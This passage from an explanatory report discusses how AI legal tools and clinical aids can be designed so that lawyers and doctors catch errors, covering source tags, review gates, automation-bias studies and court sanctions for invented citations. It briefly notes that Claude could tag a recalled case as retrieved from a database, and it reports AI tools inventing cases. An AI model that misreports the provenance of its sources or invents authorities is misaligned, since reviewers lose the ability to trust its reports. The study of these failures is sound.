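A fixed checklist can also help by making gaps visible. Every research memo could include a row for the governing statute, the highest court's latest decision, the later history of each cited case and the strongest authority on the other side. If the last row reads "none found", the lawyer knows where to search. In a memo written as continuous prose, she might not notice that the other side's best case is missing. But a checklist covers only what its author expected, and a tool can make the research look complete by filling a row with a weak case.

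Software can also find some omissions. A tool with access to a citator, for example, can run every cited case through it before the lawyer sees the memo.

### Claude for Legal

Anthropic's legal products for Claude combine several of these devices. In May 2026, Anthropic released 12 plugins for lawyers and more than 20 connectors (*Claude for the legal industry*). A plugin is a package of instructions for recurring tasks, such as reviewing a supplier's contract. A connector gives Claude access to an outside system, such as a legal research database. The plugins are open source, so anyone can read the instructions.

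In the general description that accompanies them (the README file), Anthropic calls every output a "draft for attorney review" and says that a lawyer reviews, verifies and takes responsibility for anything that leaves the office. The label by itself is a disclaimer, since the reviewer's task would be the same without it, but other parts of the design give her more help.

Claude puts a reviewer note above each finished document. If no research tool is connected, Claude states in the note that the sources are unverified and marks every citation [verify], according to *Product Counsel Plugin*, which describes a plugin for lawyers who review new products.

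*Vendor Agreement Review*, the plugin instructions for checking suppliers' contracts, sets out a tag for each kind of source.

| Tag on the citation | Where it came from | What the lawyer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a research tool or official site | Claude retrieved it there | Whether it supports the claim and is still good law |
| "web search — verify" | A web page | The same, and whether the page is reliable |
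| "model knowledge — verify" | Claude's training data | The same, and whether the source exists |
| "user provided" | The other side's draft or the firm's files | Whether the person who wrote it was right |

The instructions recommend checking the "verify" citations first and forbid Claude to remove the tags. This order is sensible because a citation Claude recalls from training is more likely to be invented. But the tags record only where a source came from. The README goes too far in saying the connectors "are what make the cites trustworthy". The tools Magesh and colleagues tested also had access to real databases. If a lawyer checks only the citations marked "verify", she may accept a real case from Westlaw that doesn't support the claim.

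*Vendor Agreement Review* deals with this partly by having Claude quote the contract. For each problem, Claude gives the company's standard position, the exact words of the contract, the gap between them and a proposed change. A lawyer can compare the first two directly. Claude doesn't have to quote each case or statute it cites, so the contract findings have better support than the legal research.

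The instructions also cover some omissions. If a search for a legal rule returns little, Claude must report what it found and stop. It may not fill the gap from its own knowledge or the web unless the lawyer agrees. If the contract incorporates a data processing agreement that is available only at a web address, Claude must say that it has not read the agreement, and may not treat it as missing. Otherwise the lawyer might ask the supplier to write a new agreement instead of opening the existing one.

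Claude also has to state its assumptions about jurisdiction. It compares a contract with the company's own negotiating positions, which reflect the law of one place. If the law of another place governs the contract, Claude must warn that a position may not be enforceable there.

One entry in a published copy of these instructions cites California's automatic renewal rules as "CA GBL §17600-17606". The section numbers are right, but the rules are in California's Business and Professions Code. "GBL" stands for New York's General Business Law, which the same list cites correctly for New York. The entry is marked "jurisdiction — verify", and a lawyer who acts on the mark will find the mistake in a minute, but one who has stopped noticing the mark might copy the citation into her memo.

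Gates also interrupt the work before some actions. Before sending changes to the other side for a user who isn't a lawyer, Claude asks whether an attorney has reviewed them. Without an explicit yes, it doesn't send them and instead offers a one-page brief for the user to take to an attorney. For any user, Claude needs an explicit instruction before it sends anything for signature. The gate for non-lawyers depends on the user answering honestly.

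In Claude for Legal, "provisional" has a narrower meaning than it does in the term "provisional finding". A user who hasn't given the plugin the company's positions can ask for a provisional review. Claude then assumes US law and a moderate appetite for risk, and tags every finding [PROVISIONAL]. Findings without the tag still need a lawyer's review.

These devices are written instructions to a language model, which may not always follow them. Claude could tag a case as coming from Westlaw when it had recalled the case from training. A firm can check for such errors by comparing a sample of tags with the research database's record of what Claude retrieved.

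It isn't clear that the devices help lawyers catch errors. The README gives no test results and, as Williams found, existing studies of legal AI don't measure how easily a reviewer would notice a mistake. A suitable test would plant several errors in a memo, give one group of lawyers a copy with the tags and another group a copy without them, and count how many errors each group found. Some errors should be in citations tagged as coming from a research database, to show whether the tags make lawyers check those citations less carefully.

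In its deployment guide, Anthropic suggests measuring success by how much time a firm saves and how often lawyers keep Claude's draft without a meaningful rewrite. These measures wouldn't answer the question, because a lawyer who misses an error and keeps the draft improves both figures. Physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues who sent faulty replies unedited would also have counted as successes.

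### Evidence and explanations

Many tools also explain their answers, but an explanation is the tool's own account, whereas evidence exists independently of the tool. In the sales manager's case, the text of *Harlow v. Dent* is evidence. A paragraph from the tool about why the case applies is an explanation, and it may repeat an error in the answer.

Jabbour and colleagues tested AI explanations on 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the cause. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Among clinicians who also saw an explanation highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, accuracy still fell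 by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

Having the X-ray and the patient's details didn't protect the clinicians either. The highlighting showed which area the model had used, but they still had to work out whether that area justified the diagnosis. A lawyer reading a quoted sentence has an easier task because she can compare its words with the claim. The result therefore weakens the case for explanations more than the case for quotations.

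Warren and colleagues studied explanations and evidence together in a fact-checking experiment. They recruited 208 lay people online, and each judged eight claims with an AI system's help. For every claim, the screen showed the system's verdict (true or false), its certainty level, and two expandable boxes with the documents it had used. Participants had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

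One group saw no explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

| Explanation | Opened every document | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

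The explanations made people less likely to open all the documents, but had no detectable effect on how often they used the system's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Participants said they based 67.8% of their decisions at least partly on the documents, compared with 51.8% for the explanations. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less, though both links were weak.

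The explanations in this experiment quoted the documents, and some participants used them to spot mistakes in the system's reasoning. That may be why the explanations did no detectable harm. Warren and colleagues point to earlier studies in which fluent summaries led people to wrong conclusions. Participants had mixed opinions of the explanations of uncertainty, and one called some of them "very contradictory and confused", which is another reason for a tool to state its doubts briefly.

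All three groups could read the documents, so the experiment can't show whether evidence reduces over-reliance. Even with the evidence one click away, people used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Participants had only two documents per claim, and the researchers had told them to treat both as reasonably reliable. Lawyers are more used to reading sources critically, but court decisions are far longer than these documents.

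The experiment is more useful as a guide to where evidence should appear. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies that linked to outside web pages, people clicked the links only 10–28% of the time, and about 7% of the time in one that used health questions. The tasks differed, so easier access may not explain the whole gap. Still, designers have good reason to show the passage on the same screen, when they can, rather than only link to it.

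The tool should also name the source. In one study, the researchers left out who had written the documents, and some participants found the documents hard to trust. Others looked for clues and tended to believe documents that contained statistics. For a court decision, the tool should put the court and date beside the quotation, because a lawyer needs to know whether the decision binds the judge in her case.

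### When checking uses up the time saved

Better sources matter partly because checking a tool's output can use up the time the tool saves. Yuvaraj (2025) named this problem in *The Verification-Value Paradox* and argued that AI will often have negligible value to lawyers once they account for the work of checking.

Suppose an AI draft of a brief saves a lawyer 60 minutes of research and writing, and it has 12 citations.

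| Time to check each citation | Total checking time | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 72 minutes | 12 minutes lost |
| 5 minutes | 60 minutes | No gain or loss |
| 2 minutes | 24 minutes | 36 minutes saved |

If *S* is the time the draft saves, *n* the number of citations and *c* the time to check each one, the net saving is *S* − *nc*. The lawyer saves time only if *c* is less than *S* ÷ *n*, which is five minutes here. With only a case name, she might need six minutes to find the decision and the relevant passage. If the tool shows her the passage with a link, two minutes may be enough. So showing the passage can turn a net loss of time into a saving, even if the tool's answers are no more accurate.

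Source tags can help a reviewer decide how long to spend checking each citation. If nine citations have a quoted passage and three come from the model's memory, she might spend two minutes on each of the nine and six on each of the other three. The review would then take 36 minutes instead of 60.

LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* summarises Yuvaraj's view that automated systems don't remove the work of checking, because they may share the risk of untrue output and opaque reasoning. The results on AI citation checkers support this view. But a lawyer given a quoted passage can read the court's words herself, without having to trust another AI system.

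Yuvaraj's critics object that the paradox is too general. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) says that the paper isn't based on new empirical evidence, and that firms adopt AI for parts of their work and don't need it to help with everything. Yuvaraj himself calls the idea a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Law Journal Newsletters (2026) takes a middle position, that checking requires little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work.

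Some evidence suggests that the paradox doesn't always hold. The tool that Worledge and colleagues tested on law students quoted the court filings beside each recommendation, and it saved them about a quarter of their time, including whatever checking they did. Anthropic reports in its deployment guide that its lawyers cut the time for a privacy impact assessment from about two hours to thirty minutes, including a lawyer's review. But Anthropic sells the tool, and the guide doesn't include the number of errors the review caught. Both examples also involve standardised work with a limited set of documents, where checking is easiest.

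Legal research is harder to check. Two minutes per citation is enough only if one passage settles the matter. If the court stated a rule in one paragraph and limited it in another, a single quotation wouldn't show the limit, and the lawyer may need to read the whole case. If three of the 12 cases need a full reading at 15 minutes each, checking all 12 takes 63 minutes and she loses three minutes.

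Better sourcing also doesn't shorten the search for missing authorities. Part of the hour that the draft saved was research that the tool did for her. If she spends 40 minutes repeating it, she ends up four minutes worse off than if she had written the brief herself, even with two-minute checks. A record of the tool's searches might let her repeat only the weak ones, and if that took 15 minutes, she would still save 21. But she could justify relying on the other searches only if the firm had tested how often the tool's searches miss a controlling case.

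## Deciding when the professional sees the output

An AI-generated memo with good sources can still mislead a lawyer who reads it before she has thought about the problem. She may check every quotation and never ask whether the tool answered the right question. A designer can reduce that risk by changing when the lawyer sees the memo.

### Four orders of work

Suppose a bakery's flour supplier has stopped delivering and says a flood at its mill excuses it. Clause 20 of the contract excuses either side for events beyond its control, but only if that side gives written notice within seven days. The supplier gave notice after twelve days. The bakery asks its lawyer whether it can claim damages, and an AI tool drafts a memo that quotes clause 20 without the notice requirement and concludes that the bakery can't.

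| Order | How the lawyer works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool first | She reads the memo, then the contract | She considers only whether the flood was beyond the supplier's control, because the memo considers only that |
| Professional first | She reads the contract, notes the issues and a tentative answer, then opens the memo | She spends time on the notes, and may dismiss the memo when it is right and she is wrong |
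| Both independently, then compared | She and the tool each answer without seeing the other's work, and software lists the differences | She does much of the job herself, and the list shows nothing if both overlooked the notice |
| Tool silent unless it disagrees | She writes the advice while the tool checks it in the background and interrupts if it finds a serious problem | She takes silence as approval |

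A lawyer who types a question into a chatbot and reads the reply is letting the tool go first, usually without having decided to.

### When a wrong suggestion comes first

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next steps in a patient's care. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

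| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A law firm shouldn't assume that giving the review to a partner solves the problem. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch said that automation bias may become a concern in mammography screening because the work is repetitive and highly standardised. Reviewing 300 similar leases is also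 repetitive and highly standardised, so the same concern may apply.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how well these radiologists would have read the same images unaided. Part of the gap may be there because correct suggestions helped them, not because wrong ones hurt them. The "very experienced" figures also come from only five people.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did compare the same readers with and without AI. Its nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. On the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called them unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each figure comes from just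 30 readings, but the results suggest that experts can resist some AI errors. A false mark at least shows the reader where to look, so she can judge it for herself.

When the AI fails to mark a cancer, the radiologist has no AI finding to review. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of such cases. The radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at those cases.

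Written advice from a language model is closer to a legal memo. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial of such advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the recommendations unaltered, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

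The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, but the second group received flawed advice in only three. If its scores on the other three were unaffected, the flawed advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where it appeared.

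The physicians in the trial could choose whether and when to read the AI's advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% consulted it. Because the physicians chose the timing, the trial doesn't compare reading the advice first with reading it later. It does show that a course on AI and the freedom to ignore the advice weren't enough to protect them from being misled, at least when half the advice was wrong.

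### Making people commit or wait

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Hospitals have long used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. The designer of an AI tool can require users to enter their own answer before seeing the tool's answer, or can delay showing the tool's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried this with 199 lay people online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others met one of three forcing designs:

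- The participant answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change her answer.
- The suggestion appeared only after 30 seconds.
- The suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button to ask for it.

The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
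| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced over-reliance but didn't remove it. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design still did much worse than people with no AI. Over the whole decision, including the choice of replacement, over-reliance fell less (from 30% to 26%), and the drop could have been due to chance.

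Forcing also seems to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures in the table imply that, when its suggestion was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw it at once and about 67% with forcing. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it would explain why forcing helped so much on the AI's errors and hardly changed the overall result.

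People found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, though those two differences could be due to chance. The more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong, so a firm that picks a product by asking its lawyers which one they enjoyed may choose the one with which they miss the most errors.

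Buçinca and colleagues detected no difference in performance between people who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, people who had to wait for it, and people who had to ask for it. A delay is the easiest of the three to build. But having professionals answer first creates a record of their own view, which they can compare with the tool's.

### Tests on radiologists and physicians

Professionals may react differently from lay people, because they have their own habits and more reason to trust their own answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight had to record provisional answers before seeing the assessment, and could then revise them.

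| Result | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right, on less disputed findings | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, on less disputed findings | 62% | 66% |
| Correct on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Called the AI useful, share of images | 36% | 17% |

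The AI flagged a finding with a red triangle if its confidence was at least 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should have been about equally plausible, so any difference in how often radiologists reported them mostly reflects the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment with the image reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Among radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the assessment, the shares were 25% and 40%. The triangle therefore had much more influence on radiologists who hadn't yet given their own answer.

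That influence was almost absent for critical findings, which need immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged critical findings when they saw the AI's output at once and 65% when they answered first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into these findings. If lawyers do the same, requiring them to answer first may be less necessary for a point everyone knows is decisive than for a routine clause that turns out to matter.

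People who answered before seeing the AI's output mostly ignored it, perhaps because reopening a finished analysis takes effort. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's, although the AI alone was more accurate than either group. Answering first didn't take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But those who answered first felt that the AI slowed them down, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

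The study had too few radiologists to measure small differences in accuracy reliably. The four-point advantage on cases the AI got wrong is no larger than the statistical uncertainty. There is stronger evidence that timing changed people's agreement with the AI.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that physicians were far more willing to revise. They recruited 70 American physicians in the winter of 2024–25 and gave each an hour for up to six written cases. Twenty-seven saw the diagnoses and next steps proposed by a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the tool and had to revise or keep them. In both groups, the tool could also produce a table showing where its answers and the physician's agreed or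 differed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians clearly did better with either order than with ordinary references. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. They also took 57 seconds less per case, though that difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

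Among physicians who answered first, the AI's input improved the score for the diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. A third of these physicians asked the AI nothing further, yet every one of them changed an answer.

Several differences could explain why the physicians revised their answers and the radiologists didn't. In Everett and colleagues' study, the physicians had to decide explicitly whether to keep or change their answers, and the tool criticised their reasoning in words. The radiologists got a percentage and a triangle for each of 33 findings, and could move on without responding. The physicians had also volunteered for a study of AI, so they may have been unusually open to it.

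In both studies, answering before seeing the tool's output didn't raise overall accuracy when the tool was better than the professional. Answering first makes professionals less likely to follow the tool, so they avoid more of its errors but also miss some of its good advice. Weaker forms of advice, such as flags, have the same effect. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial mostly measures what people lose by resisting good advice. A firm worried about confident mistakes should give more weight to the experiments with wrong suggestions.

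Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently, even if the physician had already answered, but her answer apparently still influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when she had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Agreement from an AI that has seen the physician's answer is therefore weaker support than it looks, because the AI may only be repeating her. Telling the model to ignore her answer isn't enough to get two independent opinions, so the software has to keep her answer out of the model's input until the model has finished.

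When people do revise, their reasons matter. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who reassessed their own first readings after seeing AI output. Some changed a category because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and about as many did so because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A tool could prompt reviewers for a reason whenever they change an answer. This would help distinguish a lawyer who looked again ("I missed the notice requirement") from one who may not have ("the memo seems more thorough").

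A designer can also leave the order alone and add a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial that gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average of ratings from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which part helped.

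### A tool that interrupts only for serious concerns

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a traffic light in the opposite way, to check the clinician's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which runs inside the electronic medical record. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship.

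When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that she must read and acknowledge before continuing, though she can still overrule the warning.

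In the first version, from February 2024, the clinician had to click a button and choose what she wanted feedback on. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and rated 85 of the responses good or outstanding and none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Penda then rebuilt it to run on every visit, and had to solve several problems of timing:

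- At first, Penda considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.
- Acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of a section she hadn't finished, which produced a run of pointless alerts.
- Too many red alerts appeared for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the clinic's work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Missing vital signs stayed red.
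- Slower models might have reasoned better, but their advice would have arrived too late to use.

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the new version over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians checked the records for errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits for each error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
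| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Korom and colleagues consider this encouragement essential, along with a capable model and a good fit with the clinic's routine. A firm that buys a similar tool should budget for the encouragement too.

Red alerts were common for a tool that "interrupts only for serious concerns." At the start, 45% of visits had at least one, and by the end 35% did. Korom and colleagues take the drop as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that caused the alerts.

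The study is unusually large and took place during real care, but it has weaknesses as evidence about errors. The physicians judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians for missing details will improve the record even when the care stays the same. That may explain part of the large improvement in history-taking. When Penda followed up by phone, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, which makes the model. The study also compared AI Consult only with no AI Consult, so it can't show that a silent tool works better than one that gives its output first.

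A diagnosis can also be wrong when the AI raises no objection. A green tick on a wrong diagnosis could reassure a clinician, just as a missing mark seems to have reassured the radiologists.

### The order of work for a legal memo

None of these experiments involved lawyers, so applying them to legal work is inference. The bakery's lawyer could take ten minutes with the contract before opening the memo, and type three issues and a tentative answer:

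1. Was the flood beyond the supplier's control?
2. Did the supplier give notice in time?
3. Could it have delivered flour from elsewhere?

"The bakery can probably claim, because the notice was late."

The memo's conclusion differs from the one in the lawyer's notes, and the memo doesn't mention notice. She would see that at once because she wrote her notes without relying on the memo, whereas a lawyer who started with the memo might have checked its quotation from clause 20, found it accurate and moved on. Her notes won't help, though, with a court decision she has never heard of.

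Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that lawyers lose this kind of thinking when they start from an AI draft. He says a lawyer chooses her theory of the case when she starts from a blank page. If she starts from a draft instead, she adopts the theory already in it, and "editing, no matter how rigorous, is not the same as thinking". Clients pay a senior partner to see what a memo leaves out, and Martin expects lawyers who always begin by asking for a draft to become worse at this.

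Martin's evidence comes from classic psychology research on anchoring, not from tests on lawyers. But his argument fits the experiments above and the behaviour of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study who edited faulty replies and left the errors in. Martin runs LawDroid, a legal technology company, and his column appears on the site of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers. He is criticising the instant first draft, one of the industry's main selling points, though his remedy still uses AI.

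That remedy is to ask the tool for three different ways of framing the problem, with the best argument for each and its greatest weakness, and to tell it not to write a draft yet. The lawyer then chooses a framing and adds any that the tool missed. This should be better than starting from one finished draft, but she still sees the tool's ideas before working out her own. If all three framings depend on the supplier having given proper notice, she may assume that it did. She can avoid this by writing her own notes before she asks for the framings.

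The tool can make the notes less of a burden by writing its memo while the professional writes them, so she doesn't have to wait for the memo afterwards. It shouldn't have access to her notes until the memo is finished. It can then show her answer beside its own, list the differences at the top, and ask her to keep or change her view on each and give a one-line reason. The physicians who revised their answers had to make a similar choice, while the radiologists who rarely revised theirs could skip it.

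Notes still take time. If a firm's lawyers spend *m* minutes on notes for each memo, a share *e* of the memos contain a serious error, and the notes raise the catch rate for those errors by *d*, the firm spends *m* ÷ (*e* × *d*) minutes on notes for each extra error caught. For example, if the notes take 12 minutes, one memo in ten has a serious error, and the catch rate rises from 40% to 60%, the firm spends 12 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 600 minutes, or ten hours, for each extra error caught. If the catch rate rises only to 45%, it spends 40 hours.

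The figures are invented, and 12 minutes may be too high, since the lawyer has to read the contract anyway. Fogliato and colleagues found no extra time, and the physicians who answered first in Everett and colleagues' trial took about 9% longer. Still, ten hours is worth spending if the error would lose a client a $300,000 claim, but hard to justify if it would put a wrong date in an internal summary.

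A firm would therefore be sensible to require notes only for advice a client will act on and for questions where the memo's framing could hide the real issue. If it requires them for everything, busy lawyers will type "see memo" and move on. When the lawyer is only checking a fact against a document, such as the rent in a lease, the tool can give its answer first. For a number that depends on judgement, such as the value of a claim, the lawyer should reach her own figure before seeing the tool's, and the tool should produce its figure without being given hers.

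The silent check suits advice that the lawyer writes herself. If she wrote in her advice to the bakery that the flood excused the supplier, the tool could open a window showing the notice requirement and the two dates. Penda's experience suggests running that check as soon as she finishes the paragraph, before she phones the client.

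## Sign-off, records and review in name only

After comparing her own notes with the tool's memo, a lawyer still has to sign the resulting advice or court filing. Sign-off, often a signature, is how a professional takes responsibility for the work. A lawyer can sign a brief without opening any of the cases it cites, though clients and judges may assume that whoever signed a document also checked it.

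### What a signature certifies

*Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every paper that a represented party files in an American federal civil case. By presenting the paper, she certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of her knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Courts have worked out what that inquiry includes. The federal appeals court for New York held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must at the very least read the authorities they rely on. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has ruled that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*

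New York's state courts have a newer rule specifically about AI. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the court rules, effective 1 June 2026. Part 161 allows lawyers and parties to prepare papers with AI and says that courts should not require them to disclose this. It also contains a model rule that each court may adopt.

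Some courts ask for more. Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in Manhattan, requires parties to disclose generative AI use and certify that they verified whatever it drafted, according to a list by the law firm Ropes & Gray. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

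| Rule | Where it applies | What the signer certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Federal civil cases | After a reasonable inquiry, she believes the legal arguments have a proper basis |
| Illinois Rule 137 | Illinois state courts | The same, and that she has read the document |
| New York model rule | State courts that adopt it | She carefully reviewed the paper, and it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material |
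| Judge Broderick's rule | His own civil cases | The AI-drafted parts had an independent review, and the filing complies with Rule 11 |

A lawyer certifies her effort and belief under Rule 11. The New York model rule also has her certify that her brief contains no fabricated material, so if she reviews it carefully but misses an invented case, she has signed a false certificate. But a brief could satisfy that certificate while misdescribing a real case and omitting the controlling decision. Other duties cover these mistakes (the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 mentions missing authority), but a lawyer using the certificate as her checklist wouldn't look for those errors.

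None of the four rules requires the signer to record who read which case. The signature shows a court whom to hold responsible, but not whether the review worked or even happened. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court documents without considering what signing means.

### Three AI checks and no reader

In June 2025 a solo practitioner in New York filed a brief asking a federal court to dismiss a trademark claim against his client, Affable Avenue. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist.

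The lawyer in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) said he found cases through Google, ran some of his arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, and put the brief through an AI citation checker called Paxton AI. He then had AI check it again. He admitted that he had not fully cite-checked the brief himself. Judge Katherine Polk Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases, but she found his account incoherent and did not believe that the AI checks had introduced the errors. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI citation checkers, though much better evidence about the law. Failla added that he would have violated Rule 11 even if his whole account were true, because he submitted cases without reading them.

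If looking up a citation takes two minutes, he could have looked up all 60 in two hours. A bar association library offered him Westlaw and Lexis, the main legal databases, but he said he hadn't had time to go.

He could still have avoided the worst outcome. A lawyer for another defendant emailed him a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. Instead, he asked that lawyer to check a corrected version. When the court demanded an explanation, his response attributed a quotation to a real case, but the words came from an article about the case. A few weeks later he submitted another brief with another nonexistent case, although he had cited the right one earlier in the lawsuit. Failla then entered default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on the merits.

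In October 2026 she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the errors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). She reasoned that courts depend on opposing lawyers to find false citations.

### Four partners and an invented case

An Illinois jury awarded about $24 million to two children who had suffered brain damage from lead paint in a Chicago Housing Authority apartment. The authority's law firm filed a motion against the verdict that cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a case ChatGPT had invented, on the most disputed question of evidence.

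The Circuit Court of Cook County's order in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025) describes how the citation ended up in the filed motion. The partner who drafted that part of the motion didn't read the case and knew other partners would review her work. A partner from the firm's appellate group led the drafting team. Lead counsel gave the finished motion a "final look-through" for typing errors and factual accuracy. He told the court that he had not expected to cite-check more than 58 cases. Colleagues sent completed filings to his assistant, who filed them using a template that already contained his electronic signature.

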